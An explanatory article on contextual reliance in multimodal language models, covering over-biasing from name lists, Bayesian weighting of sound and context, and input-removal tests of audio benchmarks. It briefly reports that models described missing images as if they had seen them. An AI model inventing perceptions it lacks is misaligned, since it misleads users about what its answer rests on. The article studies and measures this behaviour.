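# Contextual Reliance and Faithful Perception in Multimodal Language Models

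## What are contextual reliance and faithful perception?

A multimodal language model takes in sound or images together with text. The text often includes context, such as a list of names that may come up, the topic of a meeting, or the earlier turns of a conversation. Context can let the model identify a word when the recording is unclear, but it can also lead the model to include words in its answer that the recording does not support.

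A clip from a company's earnings call shows both effects within a few seconds. In *Contextual Earnings-22*, Durmus, Cen and colleagues (2026) tested speech recognisers on this clip with a list of five names, all correct for the clip: Dan, Johan, Julien, Exane and Quenouille. The caller, Julien Quenouille, greets Dan and Johan. Without the list, one recogniser wrote "Don" and "Yoran". With the list, it corrected "Don" to "Dan" but replaced "Yoran" with "Julien", a name that occurs earlier in the clip. It also wrote "Dan" in place of the caller's surname.

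Speech researchers call it over-biasing when a recogniser writes a listed word that nobody spoke. According to *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026), the literature on word lists has documented the problem from the beginning. In an early case, reported in *Contextual Speech Recognition with Difficult Negative Training Examples*, Alon, Pundak and Sainath (2018) trained one model on lists of proper nouns without adding similar-sounding alternatives. When its list included both "creepy carrots" and "sleepy carrots", the model wrote "sleepy" where the recording contained "creepy". Google Cloud warns customers in its *Introduction to model adaptation* that boosting a phrase can make it appear in a transcript even when it isn't in the audio.

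Given a recording or image X and context C, a multimodal model assigns a probability p(Y | X, C) to each possible answer Y. Contextual reliance is how much the answer changes when C changes and X stays the same. Faithful perception means giving the answer that X supports, regardless of C. A model can rely on context and still perceive faithfully, as when a speech recogniser identifies the sounds in "Quenouille" and takes the spelling from a list. Perception is unfaithful when C conflicts with X and the model follows C.

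### How the models take in sound and text

Most audio-language models have three parts, as described in *SLAM-LLM* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) and *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). An audio encoder turns the sound into a sequence of numerical vectors. A projector, usually a small network, converts those vectors into a form the language model accepts. The language model then writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In the speech recognition experiments in *SLAM-LLM*, the encoder produced 50 vectors per second and the system reduced them to 10, so a ten-second clip took up about a hundred positions in the language model's input.

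Developers can train such a system with little computation by training only the projector and leaving the encoder and language model unchanged. Ma and colleagues report that one pass over 1,000 hours of speech takes about four hours this way on four Nvidia A100 processors. The language model therefore keeps the weights from its earlier training, which for most such models was on text. Other developers train all three parts together.

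The language model receives context in the same prompt as the speech. The prompt template in *NIM4-ASR* (2026), a technical report on a speech recogniser built around a language model, contains an instruction to transcribe, a slot for the speech, and then the label "Contextual hints" followed by the supplied words. The language model predicts each token of the transcript from that whole sequence. The three-part design does not determine how much weight the hints should get relative to the sound. The model learns this in training, and the result can vary with the training examples.

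Vision-language models such as LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 share this design but use an image encoder instead of an audio encoder. Findings about them therefore provide evidence about audio models, but only indirectly, since speech unfolds over time and is ambiguous in different ways than images are.

In a cascade, a recogniser first writes a transcript, and a separate language model then reads it without access to the sound. *MoE Adapter for Large Audio Language Models* (2026) points out that the recogniser's errors pass on to the language model and that everything non-verbal, such as tone of voice, is lost. If the transcript and the supplied notes give different wrong names, the language model has no recording to check either against. Even so, the survey *Towards Holistic Evaluation of Large Audio-Language Models* (2025) found that cascades generally do better than end-to-end models on tasks that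 depend mainly on the content of the words.

A model with access to the sound may still make little use of it. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared audio-language models with cascades built on the same language model. Ultravox was almost indistinguishable from its cascade, while Qwen2-Audio behaved quite differently from its own. A model's architecture alone therefore doesn't determine how it weighs its sources.

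### Kinds of context

Word lists are the oldest kind of context. Keyword boosting raises the score of listed words while the recogniser chooses between candidate transcripts, whereas keyword prompting places the list in the text input. In Google Cloud's example of boosting, the recogniser transcribed the invented words "fionity" and "ionity" as "Fiona tea" and "I own a day", but got both right once they were on the list. The choice of method affects reliability. In *How to Recognize New Words*, Huber and Waibel (2026) compared recognisers with a dedicated mechanism for word lists to language models that read the list in a prompt, and found that the prompted models were sensitive to the number of unspoken entries and the order of the words.

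Durmus and colleagues made two lists of names for each 15-second clip. The short list contains only the names spoken in the clip. The long list contains the names from the entire call of about an hour, including many that are not spoken in the clip. The long list is closer to what a company would supply in practice, because nobody knows in advance which names a passage will contain.

Some context describes only the topic of a recording. *ContextASR-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) supplied the subject area or, for conversations about films, the film's title. The title can help a language model recall actors' names that it may have learned from its training text.

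Earlier turns of a conversation can contain the model's own errors. *From Oracle to Noisy Context* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied speech recognisers that transcribe a talk one utterance at a time, with the transcripts of preceding utterances as context. Developers usually train such systems with correct transcripts of the earlier utterances. In use, the system has only its own transcripts, so a name it misspelled in one utterance becomes part of the context for the next.

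Worked examples are sample inputs with their correct answers, placed before the new input to show what the task requires. OpenFlamingo, a vision-language model, accepts sequences of images and texts for this purpose. Retrieved text comes from a search of a document collection for passages that seem relevant to the request. The search can return the wrong document, and the user may never see which one the model received.

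For all these kinds of context, it matters a great deal whether the answer is already included. Answer-bearing context contains the correct answer in a form the model can copy, such as a full transcript in the prompt for a transcription task. A hint narrows the possibilities without stating the answer. In *Listen, Do Not Copy*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) wrote hints for recordings of two people talking at once. The hints gave the time window in which each person speaks and whether the voice is male or female, but none of the words. For noisy recordings of one speaker, the team supplied a shuffled list of about two thirds of the words that an automatic recogniser had proposed, and removed exact answers such as strings of digits.

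Whether a context is answer-bearing depends on the task as well as the text. A list of five names reveals little of a transcript, but it may be the complete answer if the question is which companies the speaker mentioned. Wang and colleagues' most detailed setting falls in between, because it supplies the names and technical terms that occur in the recording and then measures errors on those terms. A better score in that setting shows that the model can use the supplied terms, but is weaker evidence that it recognised them from the sound.

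### Five test conditions

Experimenters either change the context while keeping the recording the same, or keep the context and remove the recording. The table shows five conditions that cover the main possibilities, using a recording in which someone says "call Joan". The example is adapted from Alon and colleagues, who chose it because "Joan" and "John" sound very similar.

| Condition | What the model receives | What a well-balanced model does |
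|---|---|---|
| No context | The recording alone | Transcribes from the sound, with some errors on rare or unclear words |
| Helpful context | The recording and a contact list that includes Joan | Writes "Joan", and makes fewer errors than without the list |
| Irrelevant context | The recording and a list of medicines | Writes what it would have written without the list |
| Misleading context | The recording and a contact list with John but not Joan | Writes "Joan" wherever the sound is clear enough to decide |
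| Context with the input removed | Silence and a contact list that includes Joan | Writes nothing, or reports that there is no speech |

The entry for misleading context is qualified because no model can resist every wrong hint. When the sound fits "Joan" and "John" equally well, only the list can help the model choose, and how much the model should rely on it depends on how reliable each source is.

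No single condition is enough to identify a balanced model, because a model that resists bad context may also make little use of good context. *IndicContextEval* (Joshi, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested four audio-language models on 56 hours of speech in eight Indian languages, using seven levels of prompt that ranged from no context to a list of terms from the wrong professional field. GPT-4o Transcribe and Sarvam Audio both ignored the wrong list almost completely, and their shares of wrong words moved by less than 0.2 percentage points. A list from the right field cut the share of names and terms that GPT-4o Transcribe got wrong by 11.7 points, compared with 4.2 points for Sarvam Audio. Joshi and colleagues call the first model balanced and the second context-blind, though "blind" is a strong word for a model that still gained something from the right list.

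A third model, Gemma-3N, recognised more of the listed terms when given the right list, but it made more errors overall because it often garbled the surrounding words. With the wrong list, its error rate rose by 9.2 points.

Papers name these conditions differently. Joshi and colleagues call their wrong-field list adversarial, but it is closer to irrelevant context, because a list of medical terms supports no particular wrong answer in a talk about robotics. Guo and colleagues also test their system with irrelevant context and describe the result as robustness to misleading context. Ignoring irrelevant context is easier than resisting a list that contains "John" when the speaker says "Joan", and results on one test do not carry over to the other.

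Removing the recording tests whether a model can answer from the context alone. Zhang and colleagues replaced the sound with a silent track of the same length and left the correct answer in the prompt. All three models they tested still scored 100%, a failure they call perception bypass.

### Measuring errors and changing the model

The standard measure of a transcript is the word error rate (WER). It counts the words that the recogniser substituted (S), inserted (I) and deleted (D), and divides the sum by the number of words in the correct transcript (T):

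WER = (S + I + D) / T

Suppose the speaker says "please call Joan after lunch today" and the recogniser outputs "please call John Dan after lunch". It has substituted "John" for "Joan", inserted "Dan" and deleted "today". Three errors in six words give a WER of 50%. The rate can pass 100% because insertions count as errors. In the tests by Durmus and colleagues, for example, one open-source version of the recogniser Whisper transcribed a one-word list as the company name "Sify" repeated over and over.

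WER gives every word the same weight. If the recogniser had made only the first of those errors, its WER would be about 17%, the same as if it had only dropped "please", but the call would go to the wrong person. Researchers therefore also report errors on names alone. Some of these measures count the spoken names that a recogniser missed but not the names it added. Durmus and colleagues measure both kinds of error by reporting recall, the share of spoken names that the recogniser wrote correctly, and precision, which over-biasing lowers and which is the share of the names it wrote that speakers had said.

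Attempts to change how a model weighs its sources often use one of three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training an existing model on inputs paired with correct answers, which makes those answers more probable. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a correction to them, which is the product of two narrow matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a rank-8 correction has 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in the full matrix. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers to the same input and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measuring the change against a frozen copy of the starting model.

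Developers often combine LoRA with SFT or DPO, because LoRA determines which parameters change and the other two determine what the model learns from. Guo and colleagues trained one LoRA correction with SFT and a second with DPO. To build the DPO pairs, they took training utterances on which the model's WER exceeded 20% and paired each correct transcript with the model's own faulty one. Both transcripts in a pair share the same recording and context.

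### Two meanings of "faithful"

In work on text-only language models, "context-faithful" describes a model that follows the text in its prompt over what it retained from training. The prompt text is usually more recent and more specific. If a document in the prompt states that a firm has moved its head office from Paris to Lyon, the context-faithful answer is Lyon, even if all the training data pointed to Paris.

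The same behaviour can be a fault when the input is a recording. Suppose a speaker says "our office in Paris" and the notes in the prompt have "Lyon". A model that writes "Lyon" in the transcript is faithful to the notes rather than the recording. Zhang and colleagues similarly contrast their approach with methods that supply a model with trusted text, such as retrieval and word lists. Their approach treats the supplied words as possibly wrong and relies on the audio for what was said.

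The right source to rely on also depends on the question. "Which city did the speaker name?" is about the recording, so faithful perception is the standard and the answer is Paris. "Where is the office now?" is about the firm, so faithful perception isn't the standard, and the notes may well be the better source.

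## How much should a model trust context over what it perceives?

When the notes and the recording disagree, a model that always follows the same one makes avoidable mistakes. How much weight it should give the notes depends on how clearly the sound separates the candidate words and on how often notes of that kind are right.

### The rule for combining sound and context

Let A and B be two words that the speaker may have said, X the recording and C the context. Bayes' rule gives the odds of A against B for someone who has both:

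P(A | X, C) / P(B | X, C) = [P(X | A, C) / P(X | B, C)] × [P(A | C) / P(B | C)]

The first factor compares how probable the sound would be if the speaker had said A with how probable it would be if the speaker had said B. The second factor is the odds of A against B based on the context alone, which already reflect how common the two words are in general.

The rule becomes simpler if sound and context are independent given the word. For anyone who knows the spoken word, the context then holds no further information about the sound. P(X | A, C) equals P(X | A), and the rule reduces to:

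odds from both = odds from the sound × odds from the context

A model is right to make some use of context, because it loses information if it ignores good context. It errs when it gives the context or the sound the wrong weight.

In an invented example, a nurse dictates a dose, and the sound favours "fifteen" over "fifty" by 4 to 1. A note in the prompt gives the dose as "fifty". If such notes match the spoken dose 95% of the time, the note alone gives odds of 19 to 1 for "fifty". Combining the note with the sound reduces those odds to 19 to 4, a probability of 19/23, or about 0.83. If such notes are right only 70% of the time, the note's odds are 7 to 3 and the combined odds are 7 to 12, so the probability of "fifty" falls to about 0.37. "Fifty" is the more probable answer only if such notes are right more than 80% of the time, because at 80% the note's odds of 4 to 1 exactly cancel the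 odds from the sound.

With the 95% note, a model that writes "fifty" will still be wrong in about one in six such cases. A single transcript in which a model followed a wrong note therefore does not prove that it weighs its sources badly. Showing that requires many cases.

To describe wrong weights, researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, and attach a weight to each term:

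log odds from both = w<sub>X</sub> × log odds from the sound + w<sub>C</sub> × log odds from the context

In the ideal rule, both weights are 1. If a model gives the sound only half its proper weight, odds of 4 to 1 count as 2 to 1, and the model will write "fifty" whenever it estimates that the note is right more than two thirds of the time, so the 70% note now wins. Doubling the weight on the context moves the threshold to the same place, so a model can over-rely on context by giving the notes too much weight or the sound too little. Halving both weights changes no answers and only makes the model less confident. A model that has mostly seen correct context in training may learn too large a context weight, w<sub>C</sub>.

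The 80% threshold also applies only if both mistakes are equally harmful. If writing "fifty" for a spoken "fifteen" does ten times as much harm as the reverse, the model should write "fifty" only when the probability that the speaker said it exceeds 10/11, or about 0.91. Even the 95% note would then not be enough to justify writing "fifty".

### What noise does to the threshold

Suppose the sound favours one word over another by k to 1, but the note contains the other word. The model should follow the note only when notes of that kind are right more than k/(k + 1) of the time. Noise moves k towards 1 because it makes the sound fit both words about equally well. The table continues the invented example.

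| Odds from the sound for "fifteen" | The note wins if it is right more than | Probability of "fifty" with a 95% note | Probability of "fifty" with a 70% note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 to 1 (clear speech) | 99% | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 19 to 1 | 95% | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 4 to 1 | 80% | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| 1.5 to 1 | 60% | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| 1 to 1 (the sound can't decide) | 50% | 0.95 | 0.70 |

The model should go with its own perception over the 70% note in the first three rows and follow the same note in the last two. Always trusting notes, or always distrusting them, would therefore get some of the five rows wrong.

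For quantities such as a length or a distance, the rule is a weighted average, with each source weighted in inverse proportion to the variance of its errors. If those errors have a standard deviation of 1 cm for text and 2 cm for an image, the text should get 80% of the weight. If blur doubles the image's standard deviation to 4 cm, the text should get 94%.

Language models partly follow the rule of weighting each source by its reliability. In *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) gave nine models simple estimation tasks in text, images and both. When the researchers blurred the images in a line-length task, many models gave the images less weight. GPT-5 Mini trusted the image too much in a task about distances in a maze, which is the opposite of the usual mistake. Its answers from text were nearly perfect, but it didn't reduce the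 weight of the much less accurate image enough, so its combined answers were worse than the rule would have produced.

In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested six vision-language models with conflicting text and images. When the reliability of a source changed, all six shifted their weights in the right direction, but by only 11 to 82% of the ideal amount. Many answers copied the text, and the models ignored a coarse image when it should have received a small weight.

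### Human listeners

People also let context change what they report hearing. In *Phonetic Categorization in Auditory Word Perception*, William Ganong (1980) used series of artificial syllables whose first consonant changed gradually from "d" to "t". One series ran from the word "dash" to the non-word "tash", and another from the non-word "dask" to the word "task". Listeners tended to choose the consonant that made a real word, so they could label the same ambiguous consonant "d" in the first series and "t" in the second. This tendency, now known as the Ganong effect, was stronger near the boundary between the two consonants than at the ends of each series. Bayes' rule predicts this pattern, since context should matter most where the sound is most ambiguous.

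The Ganong effect is a reason not to treat every influence of context on a transcript as a defect, but it doesn't establish how much weight context should get. Ganong's listeners drew on their own knowledge of English, and people rarely say "tash" outside a laboratory. A list that a customer uploads may be far less reliable than a lifetime's knowledge of the language.

Unlike a listener in conversation, a transcriber may also be producing a record that someone will check against another. Suppose a pharmacist compares the transcript with the note to catch mistakes in the dose. If the model wrote "fifty" largely because of the note, the agreement between the two documents does little to confirm the dose. A transcript based on the sound alone would contain more errors overall but would be more useful for this check. A model that aims for faithful perception should therefore answer differently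 from one that aims for the fewest errors when the sound is weak and the notes are good, though not when the sound is clear.

### Why a model can favour images and still follow text

Counting how often a model follows the text doesn't show whether the textual evidence was strong or the model weights text heavily. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, aimed to measure these separately. They assembled 2,765 questions about scanned documents, photographs and street scenes. Each came with an image and a passage that supported different answers. In one example, the question was "What color is the sky?", the image showed a blue sky, and the passage described an overcast, gray one.

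The team put each question to four open-weight models in four forms: alone, with the passage, with the image, and with both. Each time they recorded how strongly the model preferred the passage's answer to the image's answer, as log-odds. The preference with the question alone is the prior, π₀. The change that the passage produces on its own is the text evidence, e<sub>T</sub>, and the change that the image produces on its own is the visual evidence, e<sub>V</sub>. Their model predicts the preference when both are present:

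predicted log-odds = β<sub>T</sub> × e<sub>T</sub> + β<sub>V</sub> × e<sub>V</sub> + π₀

Only the weights β<sub>T</sub> and β<sub>V</sub> have to be fitted, once for each combination of model and dataset. Both weights would be 1 for an ideal observer, a hypothetical decision-maker that combines its evidence by Bayes' rule.

Barua and colleagues varied the reliability of the sources by blurring the images and replacing between none and all of the words in the passages with random ones. They used six levels for each source, giving 36 combinations. They fitted the weights on the 11 combinations in which at most one source was degraded, then predicted answers to new questions in the 25 in which both were. The formula explained 80 to 86% of the variation in preferences for three of the models and 69% for Gemma3-4B.

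Two simpler formulas explained less of the variation in the models' answers than the one with fitted weights. A formula that follows whichever source makes the model more confident explained 22 to 35 percentage points less, and one that fixes both weights at 1 explained 14 to 32 points less. The fitted weights also predicted the models' preferences under other kinds of damage, almost as well as weights fitted to those new preferences. For these tests, the team blacked out parts of the images and rewrote the passages to give less and less support to their answers. In one case, the passage changed from describing a ski brand as "clearly visible" to not mentioning a brand.

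The results for Qwen3.5-4B show how text can have more influence than the image even when the image has a larger weight. The table gives the average magnitude of the evidence from undamaged inputs, and that average multiplied by the fitted weight.

| Dataset | Text: evidence × weight | Image: evidence × weight |
|---|---|---|
| DocVQA (scanned documents) | 4.36 × 0.54 = 2.36 | 3.03 × 0.82 = 2.48 |
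| VQAv2 (photographs) | 6.13 × 0.43 = 2.61 | 3.01 × 0.76 = 2.28 |
| RealworldQA (real-world scenes) | 4.77 × 0.48 = 2.27 | 1.65 × 0.71 = 1.17 |

The weight on the image is larger than the weight on the text in every row. On the real-world scenes, the text still contributes almost twice as much as the image, because the text's answer is written out while the model has to work out the image's answer. Across the four models and three datasets, the text evidence was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the visual evidence. A model that follows text in most conflicts may therefore need better vision more than a smaller weight on text.

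Even weights of 1 would not make a model's trust in text appropriate, because Barua and colleagues measured evidence by the model's own reactions. Taken literally, text evidence of 4.77 means that the passage multiplied the odds of its answer by about 118. Starting from even odds, that increase would be appropriate if such passages were right more than 99% of the time. A model that overrates a passage will follow it too often even if it combines the evidence perfectly.

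The measurements are also approximate, because the team scored fixed candidate answers by their average probability per token instead of counting freely written answers. When the models reasoned first and then picked from the two options, their choices matched the scores in 75 to 82% of the cases in which they chose consistently. The fitted weights may not hold for speech, though an experimenter could take the same four measurements with a recording instead of the image.

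### Flip pairs and the preference for a concept

Basavaraj and Chandel (2026), in *The Illusion of Grounding*, measured the weights in a similar way for four other vision-language models, using retrieved documents. They showed each model an image alone, a misleading document with a blank grey image, the original image with the document, and neither. A model's preference between two lettered options depends partly on their order, so they asked every question in both orders. Noise makes fitted weights too small, so they estimated it from the difference between the two orders and corrected for it. In a simulation with true weights of 0.7 and 1.6, ordinary regression gave 0.45 and 1.20, while their corrected method gave 0.70 and 1.64.

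A model may give the document's answer because it weights text heavily or because it is biased toward that answer whatever the sources contain. If a photograph shows a dog, the document mentions a cat and the model answers "cat", the answer fits both explanations. Basavaraj and Chandel separated them with flip pairs, in which each item with a dog in the image and a cat in the document has a partner with a cat in the image and a dog in the document. A model that follows text changes its answer from "cat" to "dog", while a model that is biased toward "cat" gives the same answer twice.

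| Model | Image weight (ideal 1) | Text weight (ideal 1) | Followed text in both items | Followed image in both items | Same concept in both items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 0.90 | 0.61 | 15% | 52% | 33% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 18% | 47% | 35% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.63 | 0.78 | 41% | 19% | 41% |
| LLaVA-Interleave-0.5B | 0.59 | 0.78 | 56% | 16% | 28% |

The two LLaVA models gave text too much weight relative to images, InternVL3 gave it too little, and Qwen2-VL came close to an even balance. None reached the ideal weight for either source. The last three columns cover 816 pairs, and for every model, more than a quarter of those pairs ended with the same concept twice.

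A test that uses only one item from each flip pair miscounts these cases. A model that answers "cat" both times follows the text in one item and the image in the other. If the documents name the model's preferred concept half the time, the test counts half of these cases as text-following. Basavaraj and Chandel write that it would count all of them, which is true only if the documents always name that concept. For LLaVA-1.6, the apparent rate of text-following could be between 41% and 81%, depending on which concepts the test's designers put in the documents. The fitted weights avoid this problem because the preference a model shows without either source is subtracted before the fit.

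The share of same-concept pairs probably overstates preference, because the two items in a pair use different photographs. If the cat is easy to see and the dog is half hidden, a model with no preference could reasonably answer "cat" to both. The study is also limited because it ran the three larger models in a compressed 4-bit form and included no human comparison.

The design would transfer directly to speech. An experimenter would give the recogniser a recording of "fifteen" with a note containing "fifty", and a recording of "fifty" with a note containing "fifteen", matching the two recordings for noise. A recogniser that writes "fifty" both times is biased towards that word, and a shorter or more cautious set of notes would not correct the bias.

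### When sound and context are not independent

Multiplying the odds is correct only if the two sources' errors are independent. *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (2026) distinguishes weak coupling, in which cues are statistically independent, from strong coupling, in which they are not. The weighted average used for lengths and distances assumes both weak coupling and normally distributed errors.

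Barua and colleagues tested for one sign of dependence between text and image by adding a term that let the strength of the visual evidence change the effect of the text. The term improved the fit by at most a tenth of a percentage point, so the models behave as if the two sources were independent. In a given use the sources may actually be dependent, and a model that still multiplies the odds will then be overconfident.

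Context produced from the same recording the model hears may add no new evidence. Suppose the sound favours "fifty" by 4 to 1 and the note also has "fifty". If a person who knew the prescription wrote the note, and such notes are right 95% of the time, the combined odds are 76 to 1, a probability of about 0.99. But if another recogniser produced the note from the same noisy clip, and picked up nothing that the model missed, the odds should stay at 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80. This holds even if the recogniser is also right 95% of the time, because that figure is an average over many clips, most of them presumably clearer than this one. A better recogniser may extract details that the model misses, and its output then deserves some weight, but less than an independent note with the same record.

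Such context is common. Examples include a summary generated from a meeting's recording and the shuffled word lists that Zhang and colleagues drew from an automatic recogniser. Guo and colleagues use earlier transcripts, which come from different stretches of speech but usually from the same speaker and room. If an accent once led the model to write "fifty" for "fifteen", the model may make the same mistake again, and the first error in the context then looks like support for the second.

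Pieces of context can also be copies of one another. Three notes supporting "fifty", each right 70% of the time, would together outweigh a sound that favors the other word 4 to 1 if the notes were independent, giving "fifty" a probability of 0.76. If two of them are copies of the first, the three count as one, and the probability is still 0.37.

When two sources estimate a quantity, statisticians can correct the weights if they know how strongly the sources' errors correlate, and Ma and colleagues include a version of the weighted average that makes this correction. In the invented example with standard deviations of 1 cm and 2 cm, the less accurate source should get 20% of the weight if the errors are independent and none if their correlation is 0.5. Developers seldom know this correlation for a set of notes and a recording, but they often know where the notes came from.

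Dependence can also justify more trust in context. In the tests by Basavaraj and Chandel, many documents were captions of the same photograph with one word changed. The rest of such a caption fits the picture, which is a good reason to believe the changed word too. A blank grey image offers no such support, so a sensible observer could trust the document more when the photograph is present, and weights of exactly 1 would no longer be the right standard. Similarly, if most of the names in a set of notes are clearly audible in a recording, the notes probably belong to that meeting. If none are, someone may have attached the wrong file.

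## How can one tell whether a model used its input?

A correct answer does not show that a model used its input. One question in MMAU, a widely used test of audio-language models, asks the model to "identify the source of the moo sound". As Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, a language model can answer "a cow" without any recording. Such questions raise a model's score whether or not it hears anything. To find out whether a model used its input, experimenters have to change or remove the input and see whether the answers change.

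### How questions give their answers away

*MMGist* (2026), a study of image benchmarks, gives two reasons a model can answer some questions without the image. The wording of the question or its options may leave only one plausible answer, or the model may already know the answer. With text alone, accuracy was 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which tests expert knowledge.

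Music questions have the same weakness. *Are you really listening?* (Zang, O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark question that asks which instrument begins a piece and offers "synthesizer", "rueful tune", "acoustic guitar" and "vocals". A text-only language model ruled out "rueful tune" because it isn't an instrument, reasoned that folk, rock and pop songs often open with an acoustic guitar, and correctly chose that answer. Eight of the 11 text-only models in the study scored above 50% on this benchmark, where guessing gives 25%.

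A model can also score well on a benchmark by learning patterns in its questions. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it outperformed radiologists and every frontier model they compared it with. It must have learned regularities in how people or programs had written the questions.

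Better wrong options can repair some of these questions. Zang and colleagues generated many new ones and kept those that a text-only model found most tempting. Their perceptual index is the share of the text-only model's probability that falls on wrong options:

perceptual index = P(wrong options | question) / P(all options | question)

The average index rose from 0.427 to 0.861. Text-only models then scored close to chance, and audio-language models fell to about chance or below when noise replaced the music. Spreading the probability evenly over four options would give an index of only 0.75, so the new options steer a text-based guess towards a wrong answer. This exposes models that ignore the audio, but it also penalises the use of background knowledge that would be useful elsewhere.

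### Silence, a blank image or no input at all

The most direct test is to remove the input. Researchers first did this with text-only models. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained models to judge whether a hypothesis follows from a premise without showing them the premise. On several of the ten datasets, these models did significantly better than always giving the most common answer.

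Foo and colleagues applied the idea to eight audio-language models and three benchmarks: 1,000 questions from MMAU, 1,000 from MMAR and the multiple-choice part of MMAU-Pro. They asked each question with and without the recording. They also tested the text-only language model that each audio model was built from. The table gives averages over the eight models. Its last column, calculated from the others, is the ratio of the two accuracies after subtracting the guessing score from each.

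| Benchmark | With audio | Without audio | Original language model | Guessing | Share of score kept | Share kept above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | 68.6% | 44.6% | 37.4% | 25.0% | 65% | 45% |
| MMAR | 56.5% | 34.2% | 30.4% | 25.0% | 61% | 29% |
| MMAU-Pro | 50.0% | 36.0% | 29.5% | 25.9% | 72% | 42% |

The paper's main finding is that models keep 60–72% of their scores without audio. This figure is accuracy without the recording divided by accuracy with it, and it overstates how much the text alone contributes because it includes lucky guesses. A model that guessed at random without audio would still keep 36% of the average MMAU score and 52% of the average MMAU-Pro score. The models kept 29–45% of their above-chance accuracy, which is still a large share for tests of hearing.

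Individual models also varied widely around the averages. Without audio, Audio Flamingo 3 fell only from 75.0% to 60.9% on MMAU, while DeSTA-2.5 fell from 65.2% to 28.1%, barely above chance. Most of the audio models did better without a recording than the language models they were built from, probably because training on audio questions taught them how such questions tend to be answered.

If a model's score stays high when the input is removed, the model could have ignored the input but may still have used it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) showed this with text-only models in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They collected 600 examples that a simple model could label correctly from superficial clues, mostly in one part of the text, and rewrote another part so that the correct label changed. A model trained on the full text gave the new label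 in 75 to 90% of cases for seven of the eight kinds of edit and in 42% for the eighth, so it was mostly using text it could have ignored. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and found that some models do ignore part of their input, depending on the task and the data.

A fall in the score is also ambiguous if the experimenter replaces the audio with silence, because a model may do badly just because silence is an unfamiliar input. Li, Lin and Lee (2025), in *When Silence Matters*, added five seconds of silence to written questions that need no audio. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B solved 79.15% of the arithmetic problems with or without the silence, but on 10% of the problems the silence changed its answer from right to wrong or the reverse, in equal numbers. On science questions, silence cut the accuracy of Phi-4-Multimodal from 78.8%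 to 76.3%. Longer silences did more damage. An effect of this size could explain a gap of two or three points, but hardly one of twenty. Foo and colleagues left the audio out to avoid this problem.

The wording of the prompt also matters. Plachouras, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *BEANS-Next and ROOTS*, gave three text-only models multiple-choice questions about animal sounds. When the prompt didn't mention that the audio was missing, the models gave valid answers to only 1.3–5.8% of the questions. When they were told to guess from the text, they answered more than 99%. A near-zero score with the first prompt therefore reflects refusals and can't show whether the questions contain clues to the answers.

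Asadi and colleagues found a different effect with GPT-5.1, which scored higher when they only left out the image than when they also told it to guess. Models often described the missing image as if they had seen it. An experimenter should therefore test with and without the instruction to guess, and report the share of valid answers. A model that says there is no recording is behaving correctly, even though the benchmark counts the reply as an error.

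### An unrelated recording

Swapping the recording for another one gives the model ordinary sound instead of silence, which is an unusual input. If the model's answers stay the same, it is probably taking them from the text. A drop in the score is harder to interpret, so one has to check the answers themselves.

Plachouras and colleagues asked models whether a bird was audible in 2,000 clips, half of which contained one. Qwen3-Omni's accuracy was 90.0% with the real clips and 50.0% when noise replaced them. Noise contains no bird, so a faithful model would always answer "no", which would be correct for half the clips under the original answer key. But a model that always answers "yes" also scores 50%, as two of the text-only models did. We therefore can't tell from this score whether a model used the noise or had no input.

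A model that always gives the same answer can even appear skilled. In a task with five types of bird call, a text-only model that listed all five every time scored 46.4% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, while Audio Flamingo Next scored 44.1% with the real recordings. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) similarly attributes many of the scores that hold when images are removed to constant answers that match frequent labels.

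A swapped recording also has its own content, which may happen to support one of the options. Transcription avoids this problem because the correct answer is whatever the new speaker says. If the prompt still contains names from the old recording and the model writes one that the new speaker didn't say, it has over-biased.

Even a large, genuine drop in score doesn't show that the model used the right information in the recording. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes shortcuts in text-only tasks that work only when a model has both parts of the input. In one dataset, people who look at a camera are usually smiling, so the word "camera" in one sentence helps a model reject "the boy is crying" in the other. An audio model might likewise recognise a news programme by its jingle and guess the topic. Removing the recording would then lower its score, even though it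 had not understood any of the speech.

### A shortened recording

Shortening the recording shows how much of it a model needs. Foo and colleagues cut each clip into two, three, four or five equal pieces and asked the question about each piece separately. When they cut MMAU's clips in half, the models' average accuracy on the halves was 98% of their accuracy on whole clips for music questions, 86% for speech and 94% for other sounds.

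For each model, the team also classified a question as needing audio if the model answered it correctly with the full clip and incorrectly without any. On average, 29.1% of the questions in MMAU, 30.4% in MMAR and 22.2% in MMAU-Pro needed audio. Among those questions, no single piece of the clip produced the correct answer for 4.2% in MMAU, 3.0% in MMAR and 4.0% in MMAU-Pro.

The 3.0–4.2% is therefore a share of the questions that needed audio, although the paper's conclusion describes it as a share of items in general. That is about 1% of all questions, or roughly 12 of the 1,000 in MMAU.

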